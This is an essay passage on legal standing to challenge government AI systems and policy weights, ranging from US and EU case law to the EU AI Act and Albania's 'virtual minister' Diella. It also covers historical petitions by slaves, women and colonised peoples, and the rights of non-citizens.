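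One exception might let someone complain about the number directly. In a 1993 case from Jacksonville, Florida, building contractors challenged a scheme that reserved some city contracts for minority-owned firms. They did not have to prove they would have won any of those contracts, because having to compete on unequal terms was itself an injury. A patient who competes for a liver under a formula that discounts her future years could try the same argument, and *Bost* may help her. But the Jacksonville case was about unconstitutional discrimination, and courts might not extend it to every group that wants a higher weight.

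Causation is fairly easy to show if the AI administrator closed a sluice and the water level in her well fell the next week. If there was also a drought and her neighbours were pumping more than usual, the government will blame the drought and the pumping for the dry well.

Redressability is hard to show in the basin example because Policy A wins at any weight below two-thirds. If the legislature set the weight at 0.2 and the farmer argued that the law requires at least 0.5, Policy A would still win at 0.5.

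| Weight | Policy A | Policy B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (now) | 9.4 million | 8 million | A |
| 0.5 (her claim) | 8.5 million | 8 million | A |
| 0.7 | 7.9 million | 8 million | B |

She could win the argument about the weight and still have no water. To show that a ruling would help her, she has to claim a weight above two-thirds or find another error, such as the engineers' low estimate of her losses.

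American law relaxes this requirement for people with procedural rights. In a footnote to *Lujan*, the Court explained that someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can challenge the government's failure to study the dam's environmental effects, even though she can't prove that the study would stop the dam. If a statute required the legislature or its officials to consult downstream residents before setting the weights, the farmer could sue over a failure to consult without proving that consultation would have changed the policy. She would still need a concrete injury, such as the dry well, because the *Lujan* claimants lost when they asserted a procedural right with no concrete interest behind it.

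Even then, standing would only get her a hearing. She would also need some law that forbids the weight.

A claim over a more diffuse harm can fail even when nobody doubts that the harm exists. Suppose an AI administrator chooses which roads to repair and gives rural residents a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. Each year this moves 20 repairs from the countryside to the towns, and 2,000 rural roads that need work go without. With full weight, each of those roads would have had a 1% chance of being repaired. A resident of one of them can point to potholes as a concrete harm, and it doesn't matter much that other people have them too, but she cannot show that the weight caused hers.

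In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the US Supreme Court required an organisation to name a member who would suffer harm, and refused to accept a statistical likelihood that some member would. A campaign group with members on all 2,000 roads would therefore have to name one who had lost out, even though it would know that some had.

An AI administrator might be easier to challenge here than a human official, because nobody can rerun a road engineer's year of decisions with a slightly different attitude to the countryside. If the government keeps the system's inputs and the system gives consistent answers, an expert could run it again at full weight and list the 20 roads. The residents of those roads would then have a fairly ordinary case. Getting access to the system would be difficult, though, because an American court will not usually order a government to hand over evidence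 to someone who cannot first give a plausible account of her own injury.

### The clementine importer

The EU's test for individuals who challenge acts of its own institutions is in some ways harder to meet. They generally have to show that an act not addressed to them is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged a Commission decision that kept the duty on them high. The court ruled that an act must affect the claimant because of characteristics peculiar to him, or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else. Plaumann did not meet this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

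By the same reasoning, the farmer would fail even if her well were dry and her records in order, because anyone could take up farming beside the river. Under this test, an act that harms more people may leave fewer of them able to challenge it. Families suing over climate change have lost for the same reason.

Claimants can sometimes avoid having to show individual concern. Since 2009 they have not needed to show it for some non-legislative acts that affect them directly and need no further measures to take effect. National courts can also refer questions about the validity of EU acts to the Court of Justice. In environmental matters, 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each, can have a lawyer or organisation ask an EU institution to review its own decision. This last rule suits diffuse harm quite well, because no one has to show that they are affected differently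 from everyone else.

National courts apply their own rules on who may sue, not the *Plaumann* test, when someone challenges a member state's own AI system. Some countries' rules are much less restrictive.

### Courts that hear people with no injury

Public-interest standing lets someone sue over unlawful conduct without showing a personal injury. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged Britain's decision to help pay for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. None of its members had lost anything, so if the court had required a personal injury, the group might well have failed for the same reasons as Defenders of Wildlife. The English High Court heard the case because the issue was important, the group knew the subject and nobody else seemed likely to bring a challenge. It then ruled the aid unlawful because the law allowed aid only for development and the project was economically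 unsound.

Other countries have broader rules on who can sue. The Indian Supreme Court decided in 1981 that any member of the public acting in good faith could sue for people whom poverty or disability kept out of court, and it was willing to treat a letter as a petition. South Africa's constitution lets anyone bring a case about the rights in its Bill of Rights in the public interest, or for someone who cannot act in their own name. When deciding whether to allow a public interest case, Canadian judges weigh whether the issue is serious, whether the claimant has a genuine interest in it and whether the case is a reasonable and effective way to bring it to court.

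The main argument for narrow standing is the separation of powers. In *Lujan*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if Congress could let anyone sue to enforce the law, it would transfer to the courts the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. In a 1983 essay, before he joined the Supreme Court, Scalia had argued that judges are good at protecting individuals and minorities from the majority but bad at deciding how the government should serve the majority. On this view, voters can deal with harms that everyone shares.

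Scalia's reasoning is a serious objection to letting anyone at all challenge a welfare weight, because choosing weights is highly political. Someone who thinks the objective should favour railways over roads can campaign for that. But his reasoning gives much less support for turning away the people downstream, who have no vote.

Critics also doubt that the US Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued soon after *Lujan* that English and early American law had often let people with no personal stake sue to enforce public duties, and that Congress should be free to allow such suits. Also, if a shared injury never counts, a government can protect itself from lawsuits by harming more people.

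The other practical worry is that open standing would bring too many cases, since AI systems can now draft a competent legal complaint for almost nothing. When that took a lawyer several days, it was easier to argue that the expense of litigation would deter most frivolous suits and that judges could throw out weak ones early, as English courts do by requiring permission for judicial review. A court with open standing would now need a quick way to sort complaints.

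A campaign group may also bring the wrong case. If it argues badly and loses, the precedent may hurt people with a real injury whom nobody consulted. English and Canadian courts handle this reasonably well, because judges can prefer a better-placed claimant and admit the campaigners when there isn't one. There often won't be one when a welfare weight does a small, untraceable harm to each of the people living along 2,000 roads.

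### Complaining under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people two rights they can use without going to court. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant can be a company or campaign group, and does not have to show an injury or live in the EU.

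This right to complain is about as open as standing gets, but it gives the complainant little power. The authority must take complaints into account, and the Act does not expressly entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger, since a person can sue a data regulator that fails to deal with her complaint. A complaint under the Act must also allege a breach of it, and the Act has no rule on how much anyone's interests should count. The closest provision requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems might affect fundamental rights, including which groups of people the systems are likely to affect. Someone could complain if an assessment left out a group altogether.

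Article 86 gives a smaller group of people a right to an explanation. It covers anyone subject to a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Someone whose application for public benefits went through such a system would probably qualify.

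The farmer probably would not qualify under Article 86, because no official has made a decision about her in particular. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply, but Article 86 excludes that category. In the terms of the debate about who should vote, a person must be both subjected and affected to use Article 86, but need not be either to use Article 85.

Under the Act's timetable, both rights began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they are still weaker in practice than they sound. Several member states missed the 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would receive complaints. The Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, sets December 2027 as the latest date for the main duties on the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. Those duties include keeping the logs and documentation that a useful explanation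 would draw on.

### How organisations stopped SyRI

Organisations won the best-known European court case against a government algorithm, the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined data from different public bodies, such as work, tax, housing, debt and benefits records, and flagged people who seemed more likely to commit fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. They kept the risk model secret and did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, so hardly anyone could have proved in court that it had harmed them personally.

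Dutch law let others sue instead. A foundation or association can go to court to protect interests that a group of people share, if its statutes commit it to those interests. The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, several privacy and civil rights groups, a council representing users of social services and two well-known writers brought the case. The country's largest trade union federation joined them.

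In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life. The court accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against people in poor areas. The government did not appeal. The challengers therefore got rid of the whole system without having to show that its goal was wrong. The ruling would not have stopped the government from pursuing the same goal with a more transparent system.

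### A duty to notify that nobody can enforce

In the United States, who can challenge a government's AI system depends a good deal on the documents in which each state sets rules for its own systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) follows North Carolina as it wrote its rules. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released an AI roadmap in July 2026. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. AI models suggested how to code the text, and researchers checked the results.

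An AI rule can help the government keep track of which systems it runs and who is responsible for them. It can also let an affected person find out that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected. North Carolina has made much more progress on the first. Its agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and monitor them, and an executive order of September 2025 requires each cabinet agency to have an AI oversight team.

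The state's rules also say that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its use of AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. If an official breaks the rules by failing to send the notice, the person who should have received it therefore cannot sue to enforce the requirement.

This gap has little to do with the federal test, because state courts do not have to follow *Lujan*. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person need not show injury in fact if a state law authorises them to sue. The state's legislature could turn the duty into a right by statute.

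It has not done so, and the interviews help explain why. The governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can let people sue. A complaints process also needs staff, and one member of the council said the people who would carry out the commitments were already overwhelmed. The same member said that the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

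The advisory roadmap recommends a public feedback channel by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff to whom people can take concerns by December 2027. It also recommends that AI not make final decisions on benefits. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in effect in the documents they reviewed that gave a person a specific right to challenge or correct a decision the state made with AI.

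People still have older rights of appeal. Someone refused public assistance in North Carolina can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then a court, whether or not a computer was involved in the decision. She can see her case file on appeal, but she has little reason to ask about an algorithm she has never heard of, so an enforceable right to be told about it would matter.

The documents provide more recourse for people harmed by someone other than the state. A person depicted in an AI-generated sexual image can already sue for damages and have the image destroyed. A bill stuck in committee would let people sue over other deepfakes, and another would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. For harms from the state's own systems, the roadmap provides for human decision-makers and a feedback form.

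The interviews covered only one state and were with people who advise its government, not people its systems had affected. But the federal government has also reversed itself on the same point. In 2020 it told agencies to list their uses of AI. In 2024 it told them to notify people and let them opt out, and in April 2025 it removed both of those requirements but kept the lists and a right of appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that publishing such lists could make people trust a government's AI before there is any binding way to challenge it.

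### Who brings challenges, and how governments resist them

People also fight AI systems through protests, press campaigns and complaints to regulators. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, who led the challenge varied with the kind of harm. Individuals usually complained or sued when a system had harmed them in an identifiable way, such as by giving them a wrong grade. Public-interest groups tended to take up harms that were spread thinly across many people or legally unclear. Unions and professional bodies sometimes acted before anyone had been harmed. Regulators could also be the weaker party. Several European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but it has avoided paying most of the money by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

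Thinly spread harms were harder to contest. Job applicants who said Workday's screening software discriminated against them had to deal with thousands of applications to many employers, and with a company that said it only supplied the tool. A court rejected that defence, but the case was still unresolved when the study appeared. By contrast, British students got rid of the algorithm that set their A-level grades in the same year it was used. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government could easily use teachers' assessments instead.

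Governments often tried to block legal challenges to their systems. When disabled people in Arkansas sued over cuts to their home care, the state argued that they had to finish its internal appeals first, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument. São Paulo authorities claimed that their metro's facial recognition system was exempt from data protection law.

Idaho said that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The claimants then argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, which they could show without seeing inside the formula. In 2017 they won an order requiring a replacement, but fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not finished replacing the formula. The farmer, too, may get further in court by complaining that nobody will tell her the weight, or let her respond to it, than by complaining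 that the weight is too low.

Some organisations have tried to blame the AI system. Air Canada, for example, told a customer that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Albania's Constitutional Court recently had to consider a similar question in a case about a government minister.

### The case against Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* described a new virtual ministry that would oversee public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. Formally, the post rested on two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his ministers.

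Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They said the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. They could do this without showing that Diella had harmed them, because Albania lets a fifth of the members of parliament bring certain constitutional questions to the court.

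The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. It considered three possible routes and found none available, according to its announcement, which is reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

The court can review general rules made by public bodies, but it decided that the decrees were not general rules because they affected only the prime minister. It can also settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but the members of parliament lacked standing because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella' Appointment* (2026) also reports. Finally, the court can check whether an office-holder is eligible for office, but it found that this case did not involve an office-holder.

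The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders. In the court's view, Diella was not a person and had no rights of its own. It was also not a minister or a ministry in the legal sense, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional.

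Although the government had announced Diella as a minister, the court could not examine the appointment because Diella was not really one. But the judges also said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them. If so, whatever Diella does is legally the act of a human official, and people can challenge that official in the usual ways. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would then fail in Albania.

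The actor Anila Bisha brought a separate case over the use of her face and voice for Diella. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on the government's online services portal. She says that nobody told her she would become a minister. She sued the cabinet, the prime minister, the state IT agency and the company that helped to make the avatar, asking for €1 million and an order suspending the use of her image. The court was due to consider the suspension request on 23 February 2026. The government said that her claim had no basis.

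Courts everywhere recognise the kind of injury Bisha has, but it has nothing to do with how Diella treats bids for contracts. Rama had promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", and neither case tested whether that was the right goal or what it might leave out. A company that lost a tender because of Diella's analysis would be a more natural claimant than the members of parliament, but it would mostly want the contract and might have no interest in changing Diella's objective for anyone else.

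## How did people without recognised standing change the law?

If no court or regulator will hear the downstream farmer, she can look for someone with standing to raise her complaint, try another jurisdiction, or help build enough public pressure to change the policy. People whom governments refused to hear have used all three routes. Advocates of wide standing often cite this history. They argue that governments once refused to hear slaves, women and colonised peoples, and treated them very badly, so they are probably wronging some of the people they refuse to hear now.

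### The petition from 22 slaves

In the 1830s, Americans who could not vote could still petition Congress if a member agreed to present their petition. Opponents of slavery concentrated on Washington, D.C., because Congress governed it directly. According to the National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery*, they sent more than 130,000 petitions about slavery in the city in 1837–38. The House had already voted in May 1836, by 117 to 68, to set aside all petitions about slavery without hearing them, and it renewed this "gag rule" in January 1837.

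John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented a Massachusetts district, kept presenting the petitions. On 6 February 1837 he told the Speaker, James K. Polk, that he had a paper from 22 people who declared themselves to be slaves, and asked whether the gag rule covered it. Either answer was awkward, because if the rule applied, the House would be treating slaves like any other petitioners, and if it didn't, Adams could try to get the paper a hearing. Polk said the case was so novel that the House should decide.

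The transcript *John Quincy Adams* records that members then shouted for the House to expel Adams. Julius Alford of Georgia said he would move to burn the petition. Dixon Lewis of Alabama said southern members should go home unless the House punished Adams, and proposed to censure him for inciting insurrection by "extending to slaves a privilege only belonging to freemen". None of them had read the petition. Adams eventually told them that it asked for the opposite of abolition. Waddy Thompson of South Carolina then rewrote his own censure motion to accuse Adams of trifling with the House by letting members believe the petition sought abolition.

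In a letter to his constituents, Adams said he suspected that a slaveholder had persuaded his slaves to sign the petition. It asked northern members to stop presenting antislavery petitions, and asked the House to expel any who persisted, which would have included Adams. Some signatories had only made a mark and others wrote like people with little schooling, as they would have whoever had chosen the words. The House never found out who had chosen them, because it never received the petition. Its refusal to listen to slaves also made them easier to impersonate, since slaves who disagreed with the petition could not send their own.

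According to DocsTeach, a site for history teachers, Adams believed that everyone, enslaved or free, had the right to petition. Adams was more cautious in his letter. He doubted that slaves could petition for anything incompatible with their being slaves, but was sure they could petition about their other grievances. So they could perhaps complain about a particular cruelty but not about slavery itself. The farmer would be in a similar position if a tribunal let her correct the engineers' figures but not question her welfare weight. Adams added that slaves certainly had the right to oppose abolition, because their masters could not speak for them on this matter.

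The debate lasted several days. George Dromgoole of Virginia proposed censuring Adams because he had "given color to the idea that slaves have the right of petition", as quoted in Readex's *An Engine of the Most Diabolical Oppression*. Adams ridiculed this "new crime" of giving colour to ideas, and the House gave up on censuring him. On 11 February it voted 162 to 18 for a resolution that slaves do not have the right of petition that the Constitution secures to the people of the United States.

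### Who was left to object?

Slaves could not petition, and many people thought northerners should not petition about slavery either, because it did not affect them. In The Liberator's *From the Richmond Enquirer* (1837), a Virginian newspaper asked how Massachusetts would like it if Virginia petitioned Congress about the working hours of northern apprentices. Adams himself had taken a similar view two years earlier, in a letter quoted in *John Quincy Adams, Slavery, and the Disappearance of the Right of Petition* (1991). He told a Quaker that Congress should not end slavery in the District at the request of people the law would not affect.

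Letting only affected people object resembles the all-affected principle, but it leaves out the people whom slavery affected most. If the law does not recognise slaves as people who can object, only slaveholders and their neighbours can. More than 1,000 citizens of the District of Columbia petitioned against slavery in 1828, but no other such petition came from there in that period.

The gag rule was also one-sided in practice. *Rise and Fall of the Slave Power in America*, by the antislavery politician Henry Wilson, describes a petition from the mayor of Washington and others asking the House not to receive antislavery petitions. The House let the congressman who presented it denounce abolitionists at length.

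Adams gave the petitioners a sponsor with standing. He could take the risk because his own voters supported him. In 1842 he presented a petition from 45 citizens of Haverhill, Massachusetts, who wanted to dissolve the Union, and southern members again tried to censure him. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, he dared them to expel him, since his constituents would send him back. After two weeks the House voted 106 to 93 to drop the matter.

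The gag rule also created public pressure. Senator Silas Wright of New York, who disliked the abolitionists, had warned in 1836 that refusing their petitions would win them public sympathy (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *The Petition Controversy*). He seems to have been right. Abolition societies had at most 100,000 members, but many more people signed the petitions, probably including some who cared more about the right to petition than about slavery. In December 1844 the House repealed the rule on Adams's motion.

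Repeal got the petitions a hearing but did not free anyone. Slavery in the District lasted until April 1862. By then most southern members had gone home, as Lewis had suggested, because their states had left the Union. Even then, the law that ended slavery there dealt mainly with the owners' losses. It required commissioners to receive owners' petitions for compensation, up to an average of $300 for each person freed, according to the text reproduced in the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The District of Columbia Compensated Emancipation Act of 1862*. Another law that July let people petition for their own freedom papers if their owners had not filed a claim.

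### Women who petitioned before they could vote

Women could not vote for Congress either, but the House was more willing to receive their petitions. On 9 January 1837, before the House renewed the gag rule, Adams presented a petition against slavery from 228 women of South Weymouth, Massachusetts. Another transcript titled *John Quincy Adams* shows that he introduced them as the wives and daughters of his constituents, which gave them some standing through the men. Thomas Glascock of Georgia objected, saying he suspected that "mischievous and designing men" had improperly influenced the women who signed such petitions. The House voted 137 to 75 to receive this one.

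Glascock's suspicion was the same kind that Adams would have about the 22 slaves a month later, but the South Weymouth women's petition was easier to check. The women could hold meetings, write to newspapers and collect more signatures, while a slave who contradicted his master risked a whipping or worse.

Women's petitions for the vote had very different results in Britain and New Zealand. In 1866 the philosopher and MP John Stuart Mill presented Parliament with a petition signed by about 1,500 British women. His proposal to give women the vote lost by 196 to 73 the next year, and no British woman could vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. In New Zealand, nearly 32,000 women signed petitions in 1893, and women won the vote that September. The petitions showed how many women wanted the vote, but the bill passed the upper house by only two votes, after two opponents switched sides,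 annoyed by the prime minister's tactics.

Women also disagreed with one another about suffrage. From 1908, British opponents, many of them women, collected more than 300,000 signatures against it. A sponsor who presented only one side's petition could easily have misrepresented what women wanted, even if every signature was genuine. Any theory of proxies has to address how to choose and check such representatives.

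American women who went to court had less success. Virginia Minor, a suffragist in Missouri, sued a registrar who had refused to register her to vote. She had to sue jointly with her husband because she was married. In 1875 the Supreme Court agreed that she was a citizen, but ruled unanimously that citizenship did not give her the right to vote. American women got a constitutional right to vote in 1920, through decades of campaigning and the support of men who could already vote.

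### Dred Scott tries two sets of courts

When Dred Scott and his wife Harriet petitioned a state court in St. Louis for their freedom in 1846, they had a right to be heard. Missouri let people sue for freedom if they were wrongly held as slaves, and its courts had often freed people whose owners had taken them to live on free soil. Roughly 300 freedom suits survive in the St. Louis court records, and more than 100 of the people who sued seem to have won. The army surgeon who had held the Scotts as slaves had taken Dred to live in Illinois, a free state, and both Dred and Harriet had lived in a territory where Congress had banned slavery.

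The Scotts won too, in 1850. Two years later the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the decision, partly because it resented northern hostility to slavery. The Scotts had standing throughout, but the court abandoned the precedents they were relying on.

Scott then turned to the federal courts, which could hear disputes between citizens of different states. He sued John Sanford, a New Yorker who claimed to own him. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), whose title misspells Sanford's name, the Supreme Court ruled against Scott by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black people descended from slaves could not be citizens under the Constitution, even if free, so Scott could not sue on that basis. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented, arguing that free Black men could vote in five states when the country adopted the Constitution and were therefore among the people who made it.

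After ruling that Scott could not sue, Taney also ruled that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories. Denying standing is supposed to keep judges out of questions they should not decide, but the Court refused to recognise Scott as a claimant and then decided the question against him.

The son of one of Scott's former owners freed the family less than three months after the ruling. The decision caused outrage in the North and strengthened the new Republican Party, which opposed the spread of slavery. It took a civil war and two constitutional amendments, ratified in 1865 and 1868, to abolish slavery and make Black Americans citizens.

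The Cherokee had already found that a sponsor's victory in court might not help them. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's case against Georgia, which was taking over its land, because the Nation was neither a state nor a foreign country. The next year the Court heard the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary imprisoned by Georgia for living among the Cherokee without a licence, and ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 more than 15,000 Cherokee petitioned Congress against their removal, but the army drove them west, and thousands died.

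### Petitions to the League of Nations

After the First World War, the victors governed former German and Ottoman territories under "mandates" from the League of Nations. The League's founding document called the well-being of the people living there "a sacred trust of civilisation", and a Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva reviewed each government's performance.

From 1923 the inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its comments. People outside the territory could write to the Commission's chairman, who decided whether a petition deserved attention. The Commission would not consider petitions that were anonymous, violently worded or in conflict with the mandate. People could therefore complain about how a foreign government ran their country but not, in principle, about being under a mandate. When the Commission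 asked in 1926 whether it might sometimes hear petitioners in person, the governments holding the mandates objected, and the League's Council sided with them.

New Zealand held the mandate for Western Samoa. In 1928 Olaf Nelson, a merchant whom New Zealand had exiled, went to Geneva to support a petition for self-government. Nearly 8,000 Samoan men, a large majority of the territory's adult men, had signed it. The Commission refused to hear Nelson and backed New Zealand. The following year, New Zealand police fired on a march in the Samoan capital, Apia, and killed a leader of the independence movement and several others. Samoans kept up their campaign of non-cooperation until 1935, when New Zealand elected a Labour government that was willing to deal with them. Samoa became independent in 1962.

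The historian Susan Pedersen argues that the mandates system mattered mainly because of the publicity it created. The Commission seldom gave petitioners what they asked for, but governments had to defend their conduct before an international audience. Such publicity is useful, but it works slowly and depends on people elsewhere paying attention.

The people of South West Africa, now Namibia, later had sponsors with much more legal power. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice in 1960 for breaking its mandate by imposing apartheid there. After nearly six years, the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president used his casting vote to rule that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not sue because they were not a state.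 The decision angered so many governments that three months later the UN General Assembly voted to end the mandate, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

### Anderson on why the powerful get morality wrong

In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that excluding people leads to moral mistakes because morality is partly a matter of the claims people can make on one another. If I hurt you, you can demand that I stop and explain myself, which helps correct my tendency to confuse what suits me with what is right. Someone powerful enough to ignore such demands loses that correction. Slaveholders could go on believing that slavery was good for slaves because the slaves could not safely contradict them.

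Anderson doubts that careful reasoning among the powerful is enough to fix this, since clever people can usually find arguments for what benefits them. She thinks their minds change through "contention", her term for the ways people press claims, from petitions and lawsuits to boycotts and revolts. She also thinks people learn from trying new arrangements. Emancipation, for example, made it possible to check the prediction that freed slaves would not work.

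When we say that past governments were wrong to exclude people, we judge them by our own moral views, which may also be wrong. Anderson's account helps with this difficulty by looking at how people's views changed. If a belief survived mainly because the people who held it did not have to answer those it harmed, and they abandoned it once they had to, that is some reason to think the change was an improvement.

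The southern congressmen of 1837 fit part of this account well. The idea of slaves making any claim on the House alarmed them so much that they were ready to burn a petition that agreed with them. But they had also read many antislavery arguments and had a lot of money at stake. If their main problem was self-interest rather than ignorance, hearing from slaves might have changed few of their votes.

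Anderson's argument therefore supports giving people ways to make claims that the powerful cannot easily ignore. A right to file a complaint may not be enough, as Nelson found in Geneva. The argument works best for people who can speak for themselves, and it is less clear how it would apply to future generations or to nonhumans such as fish.

### Does the history support wide standing?

These cases are a biased sample. We remember the challenges by slaves and women because almost everyone now agrees that they were right, and we forget most of the other people whom courts and parliaments turned away. Few people think the European Court of Justice wronged the clementine importer whose case it refused to hear. We therefore cannot use the remembered cases to estimate how likely the next excluded group is to be right.

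The exclusion of enslaved people may also have been a result of slavery rather than a cause of it. Congress refused their petitions largely to protect slavery, and a legislature willing to hear them would probably have been less willing to keep them enslaved. Imposing a rule of wide standing on the 1837 House might therefore have changed much less than the history seems to suggest.

Massachusetts had something like such a rule two centuries earlier. Its 1641 code of laws let every man, "whether Inhabitant or fforeiner, free or not free", bring a complaint or petition to any public court, council or town meeting. The same code allowed slavery, including of foreigners sold to the colonists. The right to complain was wide for its time, but slavery in Massachusetts lasted until the 1780s. It ended largely because enslaved people such as Elizabeth Freeman and Quock Walker went to court after the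 state adopted a new constitution declaring all men born free and equal. They needed both standing and a law they could use against slavery.

A weaker argument for wide standing survives these objections because it does not require most excluded people to be right. Suppose that hearing a claim costs 1 unit of time and money, and that correcting a serious wrong is worth 100. If the tribunal corrects every serious wrong it hears about, hearing everyone is worthwhile as long as more than one claim in 100 reveals one. If it corrects only a tenth of them, more than one claim in ten must do so. Widening standing is therefore much more worthwhile when the tribunal has the power and the will to act.

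People can win without standing, as most of the women who gained the vote did, but this usually takes a long time and depends on luck. The 22 slaves needed a congressman like Adams, who had a safe seat and was willing to cause trouble. The downstream farmer might find a similar legislator upstream, but she could not make him take up her case or stop him if he misrepresented her.

Forged submissions are also a bigger problem now than they were for Adams. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted millions of comments using real people's names without their consent, and a college student had generated millions more under invented names. An AI administrator that counted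 comments would have been badly misled. A tribunal could ask a supposed author whether she wrote the comment, which the House did not do with the 22 slaves.

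## When can non-citizens challenge a government that affects them?

Non-citizens can often challenge a government's decisions, but which ones depends a lot on where they are. A Polish nurse who lives in Amsterdam can usually dispute a Dutch tax bill on the same terms as her Dutch colleagues. Someone applying for a British visa can complain if officials handle the application unlawfully, but has no general right to enter the country. The downstream farmer lives abroad and has not applied for anything, so her position is weaker still, though she may lose more than either.

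### Foreigners who live in the country

The political theorist Joseph Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, points out that permanent residents of democracies now have almost all the legal rights that citizens have, apart from voting and running for office. The larger legal difference is between people who live in a country and people who don't. He thinks this is right, because many legal rights should come from living in a society over time.

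Foreign residents can usually appeal against a benefits decision or sue over discrimination. In 1886, for example, the US Supreme Court heard the case of Yick Wo, a Chinese laundry owner in San Francisco. The city had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to almost everyone else. The Court ruled that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers everyone in the country, whatever their nationality.

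In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the right to appeal did little to help parents for years. The Netherlands helps working parents pay for childcare, and its tax authority checks their claims. From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. Once they suspected a family, it could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

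Parents appealed individually, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented a group who had used the same childcare agency. The courts heard their cases, but until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted that a parent who could not account for all the costs should get nothing. The national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept raising the issue. In 2020 the data protection regulator found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and it later fined the authority €2.75 million. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent whom the authority had wronged.

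The regulator objected to how the tax authority looked for fraud. The authority stopped using nationality to score risk in 2018 and deleted the records of second nationalities in 2020, but it could still look for fraud in other ways. The parents went further, mainly disputing how much harm to a family the state should accept to recover money. They won that argument after the court changed its position and parliament held an inquiry, neither of which dealt mainly with the algorithm. They had standing throughout, and many were also Dutch citizens who could vote.

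Suppose the legislature gives zero weight to all foreigners, including some farmhands who live in the upstream country. In many democracies the farmhands could bring a discrimination claim, and a court might require the government to count them like citizens. That would not help the 500,000 foreigners downstream, who would still have a weight of zero.

Foreign residents may also be afraid to complain, because the government they complain about can often deport them. In October 2025 three American labour unions sued over what they describe as a programme that searches the social media posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions the government dislikes. The digital rights group EFF represents them, and its *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) alleges that the programme uses AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders'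 Online Speech* (2025), the unions claim the programme has discouraged thousands of their members from speaking freely online.

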